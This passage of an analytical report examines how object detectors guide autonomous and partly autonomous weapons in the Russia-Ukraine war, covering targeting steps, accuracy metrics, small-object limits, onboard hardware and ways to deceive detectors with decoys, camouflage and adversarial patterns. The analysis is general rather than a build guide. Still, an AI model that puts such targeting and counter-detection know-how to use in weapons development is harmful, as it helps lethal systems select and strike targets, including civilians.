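# Perception Quality and Decoys in Autonomous Weapons

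## What does a weapon's object detector do, and how far do weapons in use rely on it?

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. With a partly autonomous weapon, a person picks the target and the machine completes the attack. Many of the small drones that armies now build for either role carry a camera and a computer that runs an object detector. This software marks where objects are in sensor data, names their class and gives each a confidence score.

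Weapons have used images to guide themselves for decades. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes how the American Tomahawk cruise missile compared the ground below it with stored images, and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) dates series production of that technique to the 1980s. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters on its own. But those weapons looked for a programmed place or one kind of radio emission. A modern detector can look for almost anything that people have photographed and labelled often enough, and it runs on a computer cheap enough to be destroyed with the weapon.

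Almost all the combat evidence comes from Russia's war against Ukraine. Both sides jam radio links heavily, which makes drones that can finish an attack without a link very valuable. Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate about their own machines and the enemy's.

### One attack, from search to impact

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a 2025 Ukrainian strike. A reconnaissance drone had picked up signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, a Russian-held village near the border. Two pilots attacked with ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching the drone's camera feed. Russian jamming cut both links and the drones crashed. A pilot, Lipa, and a navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a partly autonomous quadcopter called the Bumblebee.

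People did the searching here. They chose the village and the buildings, and Lipa flew the drone there. Other drones leave some of this work to software, though a person still sets the area. *Smart weapons*, from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes algorithms that find an aircraft's position without satellite signals, by day or night, by comparing the terrain below it with stored maps.

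The next steps are detection (is there an object?) and classification (what is it?). Bober did both by eye, checking the camera picture of one warehouse's eastern side against a digital map. In other weapons, a detector does both. On the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone that Ukraine flies in large numbers, the software identifies objects and puts prompts about their type on the operator's screen, according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026).

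The next step is to choose a target. At Borysivka, Lipa announced that the target was locked and flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The Ukrainian ministry says a human operator always makes this final decision. Where no human does, the decision depends on the confidence threshold, the score above which a detection counts as a target. TWZ points out that this threshold is adjustable. A country fighting for its survival might set it low to get more attacks, and one under pressure to spare civilians might set it high.

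Once a target is chosen, the drone has to track it, which means finding the same object in every new frame while the drone and perhaps the target move. Tracking does not require a detector. A simple tracker takes the patch of image that the operator marked and looks for the most similar patch nearby in the next frame, without labeling it. A more elaborate tracker also runs the detector and matches its new boxes to the old one. The simple kind can follow a wall as well as a tank, which suits a target like a warehouse, but it will follow the wrong thing if the patch drifts off the target.

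The last step is terminal guidance, the steering during the final stretch of flight. Many times a second, the software measures how far the target is from where it should be in the picture and turns that error into commands to the motors or control surfaces. When the Bumblebee was close to the ground, it lost its link to both men's controls. Its software kept the target in frame, corrected direction and speed, and flew the drone into the outer wall, where it exploded. A second drone filmed the hit. Assessing the damage was also left to people, who could not tell from the video whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

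### What the detector puts out, and how it learns

For each frame of video, a detector produces a list of detections, each with a box (four numbers that give its position and size in the image), a class such as "tank" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose a frame shows a tank in the open, a truck half hidden by a wall, and a shed. The detector might label the tank correctly at 0.91 and the truck at 0.48, and mislabel the shed as a truck at 0.30. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, only the tank counts as a target. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds the truck, and lowering it to 0.25 adds the shed as well.

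Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes such an output, which Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed on his screen. A percentage appeared above each Russian vehicle. Vehicles far from the camera had lower figures, and some near it reached 90%. A score of 90% means a nine-in-ten chance of being right only if tests have shown that the detector's scores match how often it is right.

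Training supplies the numbers inside the network that turn pixels into such a list. People go through images, draw a box round each object and type in its class. The training program then runs the network on these images and compares its output with the human labels. For a common family of detectors the comparison is a weighted sum:

total error = a × (box error) + b × (class error) + c × (score error)

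The box error grows as the predicted box overlaps less with the one a person drew. The class error grows when the network gives the wrong class a higher probability. The score error grows when the network gives empty ground a high score or a real object a low one. Developers set the weights a, b and c. The program calculates which small change to each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the total, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of images.

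The military analyst Oleksii Hetman, in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the result as a computer that compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand. This is literally true of terrain matching but a simplification for a trained detector, which stores numbers learned from the images rather than the images themselves. In both cases, the examples limit what the system can recognize. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes training on thousands of images for broad categories such as "military truck" or "person". A detector trained on only those two categories cannot label an object "burnt-out truck" or "wooden truck". It can either label the object a truck or not report it. Objects and scenes unlike the training examples are called "out of distribution", and performance on them is hard to predict.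 Euromaidan Press gives the example of a system trained on too little winter data and then used in snow.

This is why footage has become a military asset. The Ukrainian ministry says that its Avengers Labs platform uses 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield, covering tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. It has opened the platform to defence companies. More than 100 firms use a second collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, which contains visual and thermal images taken in different weather and at different times of day. Developers told Euromaidan Press that labelling such footage is slow and expensive.

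The ministry also says that Avengers Labs detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams and takes 2.2 seconds per item. These are the developer's own figures, and they leave out how often the system flags something that is not there. They also describe software that helps analysts on the ground and has more computing power available than a small drone does. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, including Russian tanks in fields, even though the training data included many examples of tanks in fields.

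### Five ways to interfere

An enemy can disrupt a weapon's communication links or mislead it about its surroundings and position. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, as it did to the first two drones at Borysivka. Spoofing feeds a false signal to a sensor or navigation system. For instance, a counterfeit satellite signal can make a drone compute a position kilometres from its real one. Shumlianskyi suggests that the Hornet may carry its satellite receiver mainly to detect such interference, since the drone can also navigate by camera.

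A weapon that navigates and finds its target by camera is much less vulnerable to either, which is the main reason for building it. But relying on a camera exposes it to three kinds of deception that work on the image.

A decoy is an object or signal made to be taken for a real target. An inflatable tank, for example, succeeds when the detector labels it "tank" with high confidence. Camouflage changes a real target so that it is harder to detect or recognise. 24ur.com's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that people in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, have stretched plastic sheeting at a slant over gas tanks to hide the outline a drone's software looks for. To make an adversarial pattern, someone uses optimisation to find the arrangement of colours that most lowers a detector's score for an object, such as a person, and prints the result on a board or a shirt. The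 detector may then put no box around the person, although a human observer still sees someone holding a garish picture.

### Weapons that follow a person's choice

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, though both had tried. Drones with what the institute calls machine vision could store an image of a target and stay locked on it, even if it moved, but they could not tell targets apart by themselves and needed a person to select the target.

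Even the locking was unreliable. Russia had introduced the Lancet-3, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive on), with such a mode in the second half of 2023. Footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking on to an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The institute mentions other reported glitches from that winter and says that by February 2024 some Western experts doubted the Lancet could recognise objects reliably. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, finds no real confirmation of the Lancet's AI beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports.

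We can only guess what went wrong over that debris pile. The tracker may have slipped from the vehicle to a similar-looking patch beside it, or a detector may have scored the debris higher than the vehicle as the view changed. The two faults would need different fixes, and a video taken from outside the computer doesn't show which one occurred. This is only one video, but it does prove that a weapon can miss a target that a human chose correctly.

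Ukrainian developers also had problems. One manufacturer blamed weak guidance algorithms in the summer of 2024. Another told Ukrainian media in May 2025, after almost two years of tests, that the technology was still "raw". He said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones with longer flights, but quadcopters had trouble getting within range and following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. The cameras fail at that distance because a target covers so few pixels. A truck seven metres long, seen by a camera with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, is between four and five pixels wide at 500 metres and about 22 at 100 metres.

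So both armies turned to fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the video and the commands. They have no radio link to jam, and they rely entirely on a human pilot to see. The institute notes that wire-guided weapons are decades old. They were good enough for the purpose and available at once.

That picture has since changed, at least for weapons that follow a human choice. Ukraine's defence ministry says its units now use more than 70 different systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets. It also says that more than 200 companies in the country make AI-enabled drones, and it wants every drone at the front to have such features. However, the ministry has an interest in showing progress, and its figure of 70 doesn't show how many drones are in use. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology specialist, writes in *Lethal algorithms* that reliable numbers are unavailable,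 but that reports suggest AI-enabled drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have launched. She gives the example of a Ukrainian FPV drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025, after a human had selected the tank and the drone had lost its link.

The Hornet is the best evidence of large-scale use. Perennial Autonomy, a company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, makes it, and Ukraine has flown it since the spring of 2025. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that a defence source told the military publisher Janes in September 2026 that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 in three months, roughly 110 a day, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. One unnamed source is weak evidence for so large a number, but if the true number is even half that, the institute's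 2025 finding no longer describes the war.

Shumlianskyi describes how the Hornet attacks, drawing on Russian examinations of wreckage and on press reports. The drone flies along roads, usually no higher than 200 metres. Its software marks vehicles, and the operator decides which one to hit. From 300 to 500 metres away, the drone locks on and dives without further input from the operator, and most of the jammers that trucks carry can no longer stop it. The drone has also missed when its automatic lock did not allow for small obstacles, and in some cases it has switched targets and gone for infantry.

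Other people describe the Hornet's choice of target differently. Nick Brown of Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto military targets as they find them, which suggests that the weapon chooses its own targets (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Dmitry Kuzyakin, who runs a Russian drone design centre, said this explicitly in July 2026. He told the state broadcaster Vesti that the Americans had left both the selection and the destruction of targets to program code, which might hit a bus full of children (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By October, he was dismissing the idea that the Hornet is clever and saying it has only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026,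 *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*).

Both statements can be true, although the first is an accusation and the second is meant to belittle. A preset recognition program can select a target if no person reviews its output before the dive. Perhaps Hornet operators choose the target while the video link holds, and the software continues alone if the link breaks. That would reconcile most of the accounts, but it is a guess, and the manufacturer does not publish even general specifications.

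### Claims that weapons choose for themselves

The longest-standing claim concerns the V2U, a Russian drone, and comes from Ukraine's military intelligence and Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who examines captured drones and advises the defence ministry. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) lists what Ukrainians found inside: a Chinese minicomputer built on Nvidia's Jetson Orin module, a single satellite receiver, a laser rangefinder and a large solid-state drive. The drone probably navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. Early examples also had a mobile-data modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which would let a pilot take over. In September 2025 Beskrestnov reported a third captured drone that had no modem and therefore no communication channel. He also says the V2U has attacked crowds at a market.

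The Institute for the Study of War had described a similar drone in June 2025 without naming it. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, and observers said the drone detected, classified and selected targets without anyone authorising the strike.

A missing antenna suggests that a drone chooses its own targets but does not prove it. A drone with no radio could be flying a programmed route to fixed coordinates, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. Proving that it chooses targets requires examining what its software searches for.

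Ukrainian investigators say they have seen this in another Russian drone, the Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence The New York Times gathered from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. About six drones flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The experts found terrain images on the unencrypted Jetson module, along with code that they say showed the kinds of target the system had learned to recognise. They say an operator sent the drone to the gas station and the software picked the aim point there, most likely propane tanks.

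The drone missed them, failing to get round a building next to the station and blowing up against it, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports. Recognising a tank and finding a clear path to it are separate problems, as the Hornet's misses also show.

The case is the best documented of its kind, but the evidence has gaps. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it made the hardware, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. The newspaper's article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the interpretation of the code comes from the Ukrainian side. The Insider reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called this the first documented case of civilian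 deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Rzeczpospolita includes her condition that the findings hold up. McAuliffe classes the strike as partial autonomy because humans picked the general area. But people always pick the area, and if the software chose the target and nobody could intervene, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

Russia's deputy defence minister, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said in August 2026 that the army was paying special attention to AI modules that find and strike targets by themselves, according to the state agency Sputnik's report *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机* (2026). He did not name a model or give any results.

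Ukraine also claims to have used a fully autonomous weapon. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told The New York Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing one in occupied Crimea, where it attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians (Censor.net's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* relays the interview). No independent source has confirmed the targets or the absence of civilian casualties. Some Ukrainian developers are more open than their government, acknowledging that their systems can attack soldiers without human input (Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*). Another Ukrainian developer, DevDroid, makes remote-controlled machine guns that detect and track people, but it leaves automatic fire switched off because Russian and Ukrainian soldiers can look alike, one of its staff explained in the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the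 war in Ukraine*.

Outside the war, a Swedish demonstration in January 2026 came closer to a controlled test. A small drone with software from the firm Scaleout found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had set the mission's limits, and a pilot stood by on a live link but did not intervene, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026). The demonstration shows that a small drone can carry out every step from detection to attack, but one success on a prepared range is little evidence of how often it would fail elsewhere.

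More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that weapons which navigate, detect, select and strike in one package do not exist yet, although one of them, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides have the capability but seldom use it. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since people often say "does not exist" when they mean "does not work reliably in quantity". In June, Beskrestnov said in tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* that both sides' drones that choose their own targets were in the early stages of combat testing. By September, the Russian state outlet RT reported that he had conceded that Russia was ahead, with the V2U and the new Molniya, and that Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a mass scale (Скубей (2026), in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*). RT has an interest in publicizing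 such a concession, but it is consistent with what he had been warning of for a year.

In the newest assessment, from early December 2026, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that Russia is already using AI-equipped Molniyas against Zaporizhzhia and Gerans (its version of the Iranian Shahed long-range attack drone) against Kyiv. He expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to try to put AI into both. According to UNN's summary, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), he added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors.

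## What makes one detector better than another in combat?

The errors Lee mentions could be of very different kinds. A detector that misses a tank wastes a flight, while one that mistakes a shed for a tank wastes a warhead and may kill anyone inside. Engineers therefore measure the two failures separately. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. Both change with the confidence threshold, so neither figure is of much use unless the threshold is also reported.

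### Recall, precision and the curve between them

Suppose a set of test images contains 100 vehicles, and an engineer runs one detector over it at three thresholds. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Objects flagged | Real vehicles among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 42 | 40 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 68 | 85% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% |

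Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the average precision, or AP. A rough version from these three rows is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.28 + 0.60 × 0.22, or about 0.75. The 0.28 and 0.22 are the extra recall from each lower threshold, and the ten vehicles the detector never finds add nothing. Researchers calculate an AP for each class, such as tank or truck, and average them to get the mean average precision, or mAP, usually given as a percentage.

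The score also depends on what counts as finding a vehicle. Testers divide the area where the predicted box and the human-drawn box overlap by the total area the two cover. Under the lenient score, mAP50, a vehicle counts as found if this ratio is at least 0.5. The stricter score averages the results for cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95. *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) reports both scores for VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese cities that most researchers in this field use.

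A weapon's detector runs at one threshold at a time, so one part of the precision-recall curve matters most. A Hornet can use a low threshold because its operator can ignore bad prompts. A drone with no link has no operator to reject false alarms, so a detector that keeps 50% recall at 99% precision may be better for it than one with a higher mAP that never exceeds 90% precision.

Precision also depends on how common targets are. A detector might flag 80% of the vehicles it flies over and raise one false alarm per 100 frames. On test images with one vehicle each, 100 frames give 80 correct detections and one false alarm, a precision of about 99%. Over farmland where one frame in 1,000 contains a vehicle, 1,000 frames give on average 0.8 correct detections and 10 false alarms, so the same detector's precision drops to about 7%. Decoys lower precision further because they add objects that resemble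 targets.

### What a high average leaves out

*A Review of Vision-based Vehicle Detection for UAV-based Traffic Monitoring* (Ye and Kyrkou, 2026) compared detectors on the VisDrone dataset. One was the medium-sized version of YOLO11, from a family of fast detectors that is very common in drone research. Its mAP50 was 46.3% overall, 83.0% for cars, 45.9% for trucks and 20.4% for bicycles. The same design scored 95.1% on a second dataset, which shows busy roads in Cyprus from directly above and contains only cars, buses and trucks. A manufacturer could therefore honestly quote either 46.3% or 95.1% for the same design.

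Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the objects. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) finds that VisDrone has a much larger proportion of very small objects than AU-AIR, another set of drone images, and that the mix of sizes strongly affects results. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports that 54% of VisDrone's objects are "small" by the usual definition, an area under 32 by 32 pixels, and that 22% are under 16 by 16. The best of the lightweight detectors in that comparison had a recall of 34% and a precision of 45%. Missed objects lowered its score more than false alarms on the background did, and far more than wrong labels did.

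*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a military test. The group, from European research institutes and arms firms including Rheinmetall and Kongsberg, ran eight families of detectors without training them on military data. The test used 3,316 frames of people, cars and Soviet-designed armour such as the T-72 tank, from a site in France and another in snowy Norway. Only the project's partners can see the images, so no public model could have learned from them.

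A large version of RT-DETR, a detector that uses the transformer design better known from language models, did best overall, with an mAP50 of 29.3%. On the strict score it got 54.9% for large objects, 25.0% for medium ones and 7.7% for small ones. No model reached 10% on small objects seen from the air. Further training on VisDrone improved results on aerial images but worsened them on ground images. For one version of RT-DETR, mAP50 rose from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial images and fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground images.

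The strict average precision score requires a very exact box, so a detector that scores under 10% may still have higher recall, finding more than one target in ten. If a target is 4 pixels wide and the predicted box sits one pixel too far left, the match is only 0.6. For a target 15 pixels wide, the same error leaves a match of 0.88. A weapon can correct a one-pixel error as it gets closer. Liezenga and colleagues also found good detections that scored badly because the human-drawn box included a tank's gun barrel and the predicted box did not. These detectors had never trained on tanks, so the test shows what an army gets by downloading free software. It could get better results by training on its own images.

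A detector trained on the right types of vehicle can still do much worse when camouflage changes how they look. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. On the types for which they also had camouflaged pictures, it scored a strict mAP of 86.6% on bare vehicles and 56.8% on camouflaged ones. It scored lowest on vehicles covered with branches and other foliage (54.1%), followed by those under netting (60.4%). The pictures were taken close up from the ground, and the vehicles were generally still easy to see. The detector mostly had trouble telling types apart, such as a Leopard 2 from an M1A2.

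The group then used an image-editing model to paint camouflage onto the training pictures, and the score recovered to 69.9% with no real loss on bare vehicles. Even laying black bars across the pictures instead brought the score up to 62.6%, presumably because the detector learned to recognize a vehicle from only part of it. But the editing model could not accurately paint multi-spectral camouflage, which also hides a vehicle from sensors other than ordinary cameras, and training on these inaccurate pictures lowered the score for that type from 75.4% to 70.9%. These results come from one detector and 303 camouflaged test pictures, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

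### Pixels and seconds

Distance makes most targets small. A camera's picture covers a strip whose width is 2 × distance × tan(half the viewing angle). With a 60-degree view, that is 346 metres at a distance of 300 metres and 1,155 metres at a distance of 1,000. If the picture is 640 pixels wide, an 8-metre truck seen from the side gets:

at 300 m: 640 × 8 / 346 ≈ 15 pixels

at 1,000 m: 640 × 8 / 1,155 ≈ 4 pixels

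Fifteen pixels may be enough to tell a truck from a car, but *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* notes that a target of 4 by 4 pixels has almost no texture for a detector to use. A truck 3 metres high stays "small" by the usual definition until the drone is about 85 metres away, which at 30 metres per second is less than three seconds before impact. For this camera, the poor scores on small objects therefore apply to nearly the whole approach.

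A camera 1,920 pixels wide triples both figures, to 44 pixels and 13. If the height triples too, the processor has to handle nine times as many pixels. Developers often avoid the extra computing by shrinking every picture to 640 by 640 before the detector runs, as Ye and Kyrkou did in their tests, but this loses the extra detail. Cutting a 1,920 by 1,080 frame into overlapping tiles keeps the detail but takes roughly four to six times as much computing as one shrunken picture. *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026) doubled the input to 1,280 pixels, made several other changes, and cut its detector's miss rate for pedestrians by 40%. The new detector was also faster than the one it was based on, though the technique that sped it up helps less on the kind of computer a drone carries.

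A longer lens puts more pixels on the target without extra computing. With a 20-degree view, the 640-pixel camera puts about 15 pixels on the truck at 1,000 metres. But it covers a strip about 350 metres wide instead of 1,155, so a person or a search program must first point it at roughly the right place.

At 30 metres per second, a drone has 33 seconds left if it recognises a truck at 1,000 metres, but only 10 seconds if it recognises it at 300. Earlier recognition also lets the drone turn towards a target off to one side and lock on before jamming starts. According to Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Center for Strategic and International Studies), the portable jammers that Russian units put around valuable equipment reach about 200 to 300 metres. A drone that recognises its target only at 300 metres is already at the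 edge of their range.

The detector also gets more tries, about 800 frames instead of 240 at 24 frames a second. The extra frames help less than independent tries would, because frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture. If the tries were independent, a detector that finds the truck in 34% of frames would have a 98% chance of finding it at least once in ten. But if it misses the truck because a branch covers the cab, it will probably miss it in the next frame too. False alarms also accumulate. A detector that averages one per 1,000 frames has a better-than-even chance of at least one in 800. Developers can require that an object be detected in several consecutive frames before it counts as a target, but this lowers recall somewhat. Benchmarks that score each frame separately don't measure these effects.

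### What a cheap drone can carry

Ye and Kyrkou ran three sizes of YOLO11 on a Jetson Orin NX at power limits of 10 and 40 watts. The Orin NX is from the same family as the computer in the Russian V2U. The last column, added for this report, shows how far a drone moving at 30 metres per second flies between processed frames.

| YOLO11 version | mAP50 on VisDrone | Frames per second at 10 W | Frames per second at 40 W | Metres flown per frame at 10 W |
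|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 37.6% | 43.7 | 93.5 | 0.7 |
| Small | 41.6% | 24.5 | 62.9 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 46.3% | 11.5 | 29.5 | 2.6 |

At 10 watts, the medium version scores almost nine points higher than the nano version but takes nearly four times as long per frame. That delay is tolerable while the drone is searching but not in the last second of a dive at a moving truck. This is one reason to hand over to a simple tracker once the detector has drawn a box around a target.

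Energy use alone is seldom the tightest limit on an attack drone. Ye and Kyrkou report 0.23 joules per frame for the nano version and 0.87 for the medium one at 10 watts, while the motors of a loaded quadcopter typically draw hundreds of watts. Weight and heat matter more, and so does price, because each flight destroys the computer. CSIS describes a guidance module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law that costs $50 to $100, including the camera, well below the price of a Jetson. Many FPV drones still send low-resolution analogue video because it is cheap and reliable.

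A detector's speed on a desktop computer is a poor guide to its speed on any of these machines. The detector in *LAF-YOLOv10* ran at 131 frames a second on a high-end desktop graphics card but at 24.3 on a Jetson Orin Nano, where it drew 11.4 watts. The paper gives 20 frames a second as the usual minimum for real-time work, but that minimum applies to flight below 30 km/h, which is much slower than 30 metres per second (108 km/h).

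The best detector on a server may also be unusable on a drone. RT-DETR, a transformer detector, performed best in the military test. But *MITE-Net* (2026), which covers the detection of tiny targets in 4K drone video, excluded transformer detectors from its onboard comparison because they were too slow or lacked mature software for onboard computers.

Several groups have tried to get more out of little hardware:

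- *YolovN-CBi* (2025) used a large detector to teach a small one to spot distant drones. The small one was 82.9% faster, with comparable accuracy.
- Song, Zhang and Abu Ebayyeh (2025), in *EDNet*, ran detectors for small targets on an iPhone 12 at 16 to 55 frames a second, depending on the version.
- *A lightweight convolutional neural network for target detection in an edge environment* (2026) describes a network for military vehicles' sensors that takes up less than 2 megabytes and uses about 6 watts.

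These are all developers' own results, and small differences between such papers mean very little. The nano version of YOLO11 scored 37.6% on VisDrone in Ye and Kyrkou's tests but 32.2% in *LAF-YOLOv10*, on the same validation images at the same resolution. This gap of more than five points must come from how each team trained the network, and it is larger than the improvement of about three points that *LAF-YOLOv10* claims for its own design.

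Ukrainian developers have mostly chosen small, specialised models. The defence ministry's Avengers team told CSIS that several small models, each trained for footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were much more accurate than one large model for everything. In a European test, by contrast, Liezenga and colleagues found that bigger models did better. The two results are compatible, because the models in the European test had seen no military images, so size was one of the few advantages one could have over another. A small model can apparently match a larger one once the developer has footage from the right camera at the right height to train it on.

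### The figures from Ukraine

CSIS reports that by around the end of 2024, the range of target recognition had increased from about 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, but it gives no test data for these ranges, so we don't know which cameras or vehicles were involved, or how often the software was right. One of the firms it profiles, ZIR, says its module detects and locks on to targets from 1 kilometre away.

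The pixel arithmetic allows for this, but only if the cameras have a narrower view or more pixels than the basic one above. At 2 kilometres, a 640-pixel camera would need a view of about 10 degrees to put 15 pixels on a truck. Such ranges are still hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian manufacturer whose quadcopters could not recognise a target at 500 metres in 2025, or with the Hornet's lock-on range of 300 to 500 metres. The 1-kilometre average may refer to good cameras and large vehicles, or to the moment when a box first appears on the screen rather than to a reliable lock.

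The best-known number in the study is that drones with autonomous navigation are three to four times as likely to succeed. This also comes from interviews, in which several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that success rates rise from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%. CSIS doesn't say how many flights those percentages are based on, and it counts a hit within a "reasonable radius" as a success. The multiple is uncertain because a rise from 20% to 70 or 80% is 3.5 to 4 times, but a rise from 10% to 80% is eight times. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without such help, and compared with them the gain is 1.4 to 2.7 times.

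A more basic problem is that the number doesn't measure how much a good detector helps. It describes drones that finish an attack after a person has picked the target, which a simple tracker can do without any detector. The claim that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine has the same problem. It also looks like the same estimate restated, not separate evidence, since a unit needs about eight drones per hit on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%.

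### Thermal cameras, radar and combinations

A thermal camera forms its picture from small differences in temperature, so it shows people and running engines by night as well as by day. It can also help an operator judge whether a vehicle was running recently or stands abandoned, which an ordinary camera can't do. CSIS mentions this use of the thermal camera on the X10D, a reconnaissance drone made by the American firm Skydio. But fog, rain and snow weaken infrared sensors as well as ordinary ones, and a detector trained on colour photographs also has to learn from thermal images, which are scarcer. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) test YOLO11 on thermal and night-vision versions of KIIT-MiTA, a set of military scenes photographed by drones. They say the original set does not cover the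 variety of real conditions.

Radar works through fog and darkness and measures distance directly, but its picture is coarse. A radar beam spreads by an angle of roughly its wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a 4-millimetre wavelength and a 10-centimetre antenna, about the largest a small drone could carry, the beam is 12 metres wide at 300 metres, which is wider than the truck is long. Software can sharpen the picture by combining echoes from along the flight path, but this takes more computing. Radar signals also reveal the radar's position. CSIS says Ukraine leaves many of its air-defence radars switched off until acoustic sensors detect something, because the radars' signals could draw a Russian attack.

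How much a second sensor helps depends on the rule for combining the two. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each find 80% of targets and each wrongly flag 5% of harmless objects. If the software attacks only when both flag an object, it finds 64% of targets and flags 0.25% of harmless objects. If it attacks when either does, it finds 96% of targets and flags almost 10% of harmless objects. So a designer can give up some recall to gain precision, or the reverse, and can improve both by also changing the threshold. These figures assume that the two sensors fail independently, but often they won't, because an obstacle such as a wall or a thick tree blocks both.

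A second sensor adds expense, weight and a second stream of images to process, on a drone whose whole guidance module may cost less than $100. The software can merge the raw pictures before detection, which requires each point in one to line up with the same point in the other, or it can run a detector on each picture and merge the lists of boxes. Ye and Kyrkou consider merging lists more practical when the pictures come from several drones, because the drones then send much less data. Even then, the observations have to be from the same moment. If one picture is a tenth of a second older than the other, a drone moving at 30 metres per second has travelled 3 metres in between.

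## Why do decoys fool detectors, and what does it take to reject them?

A second sensor prevents many mistakes caused by chance resemblance, because a shed that looks like a truck in daylight seldom gives off heat like a truck's engine. It helps less against a decoy, because the builder may have planned for both sensors.

DroneXL (2026), a trade site summarising a New York Times report, describes how the manufacturer SkyFall flew its P1-SUN interceptor drone against a lightweight replica of a Shahed at a launch site in central Ukraine. The detection software, which SkyFall had trained on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions of real Shaheds, marked the replica with a green square long before the pilot could have spotted it. The replica was a practice target, so this did not count as a mistake. But if a Russian unit flew a similar replica to draw interceptors away from armed drones, the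 software would presumably mark that one too.

### Features without the object

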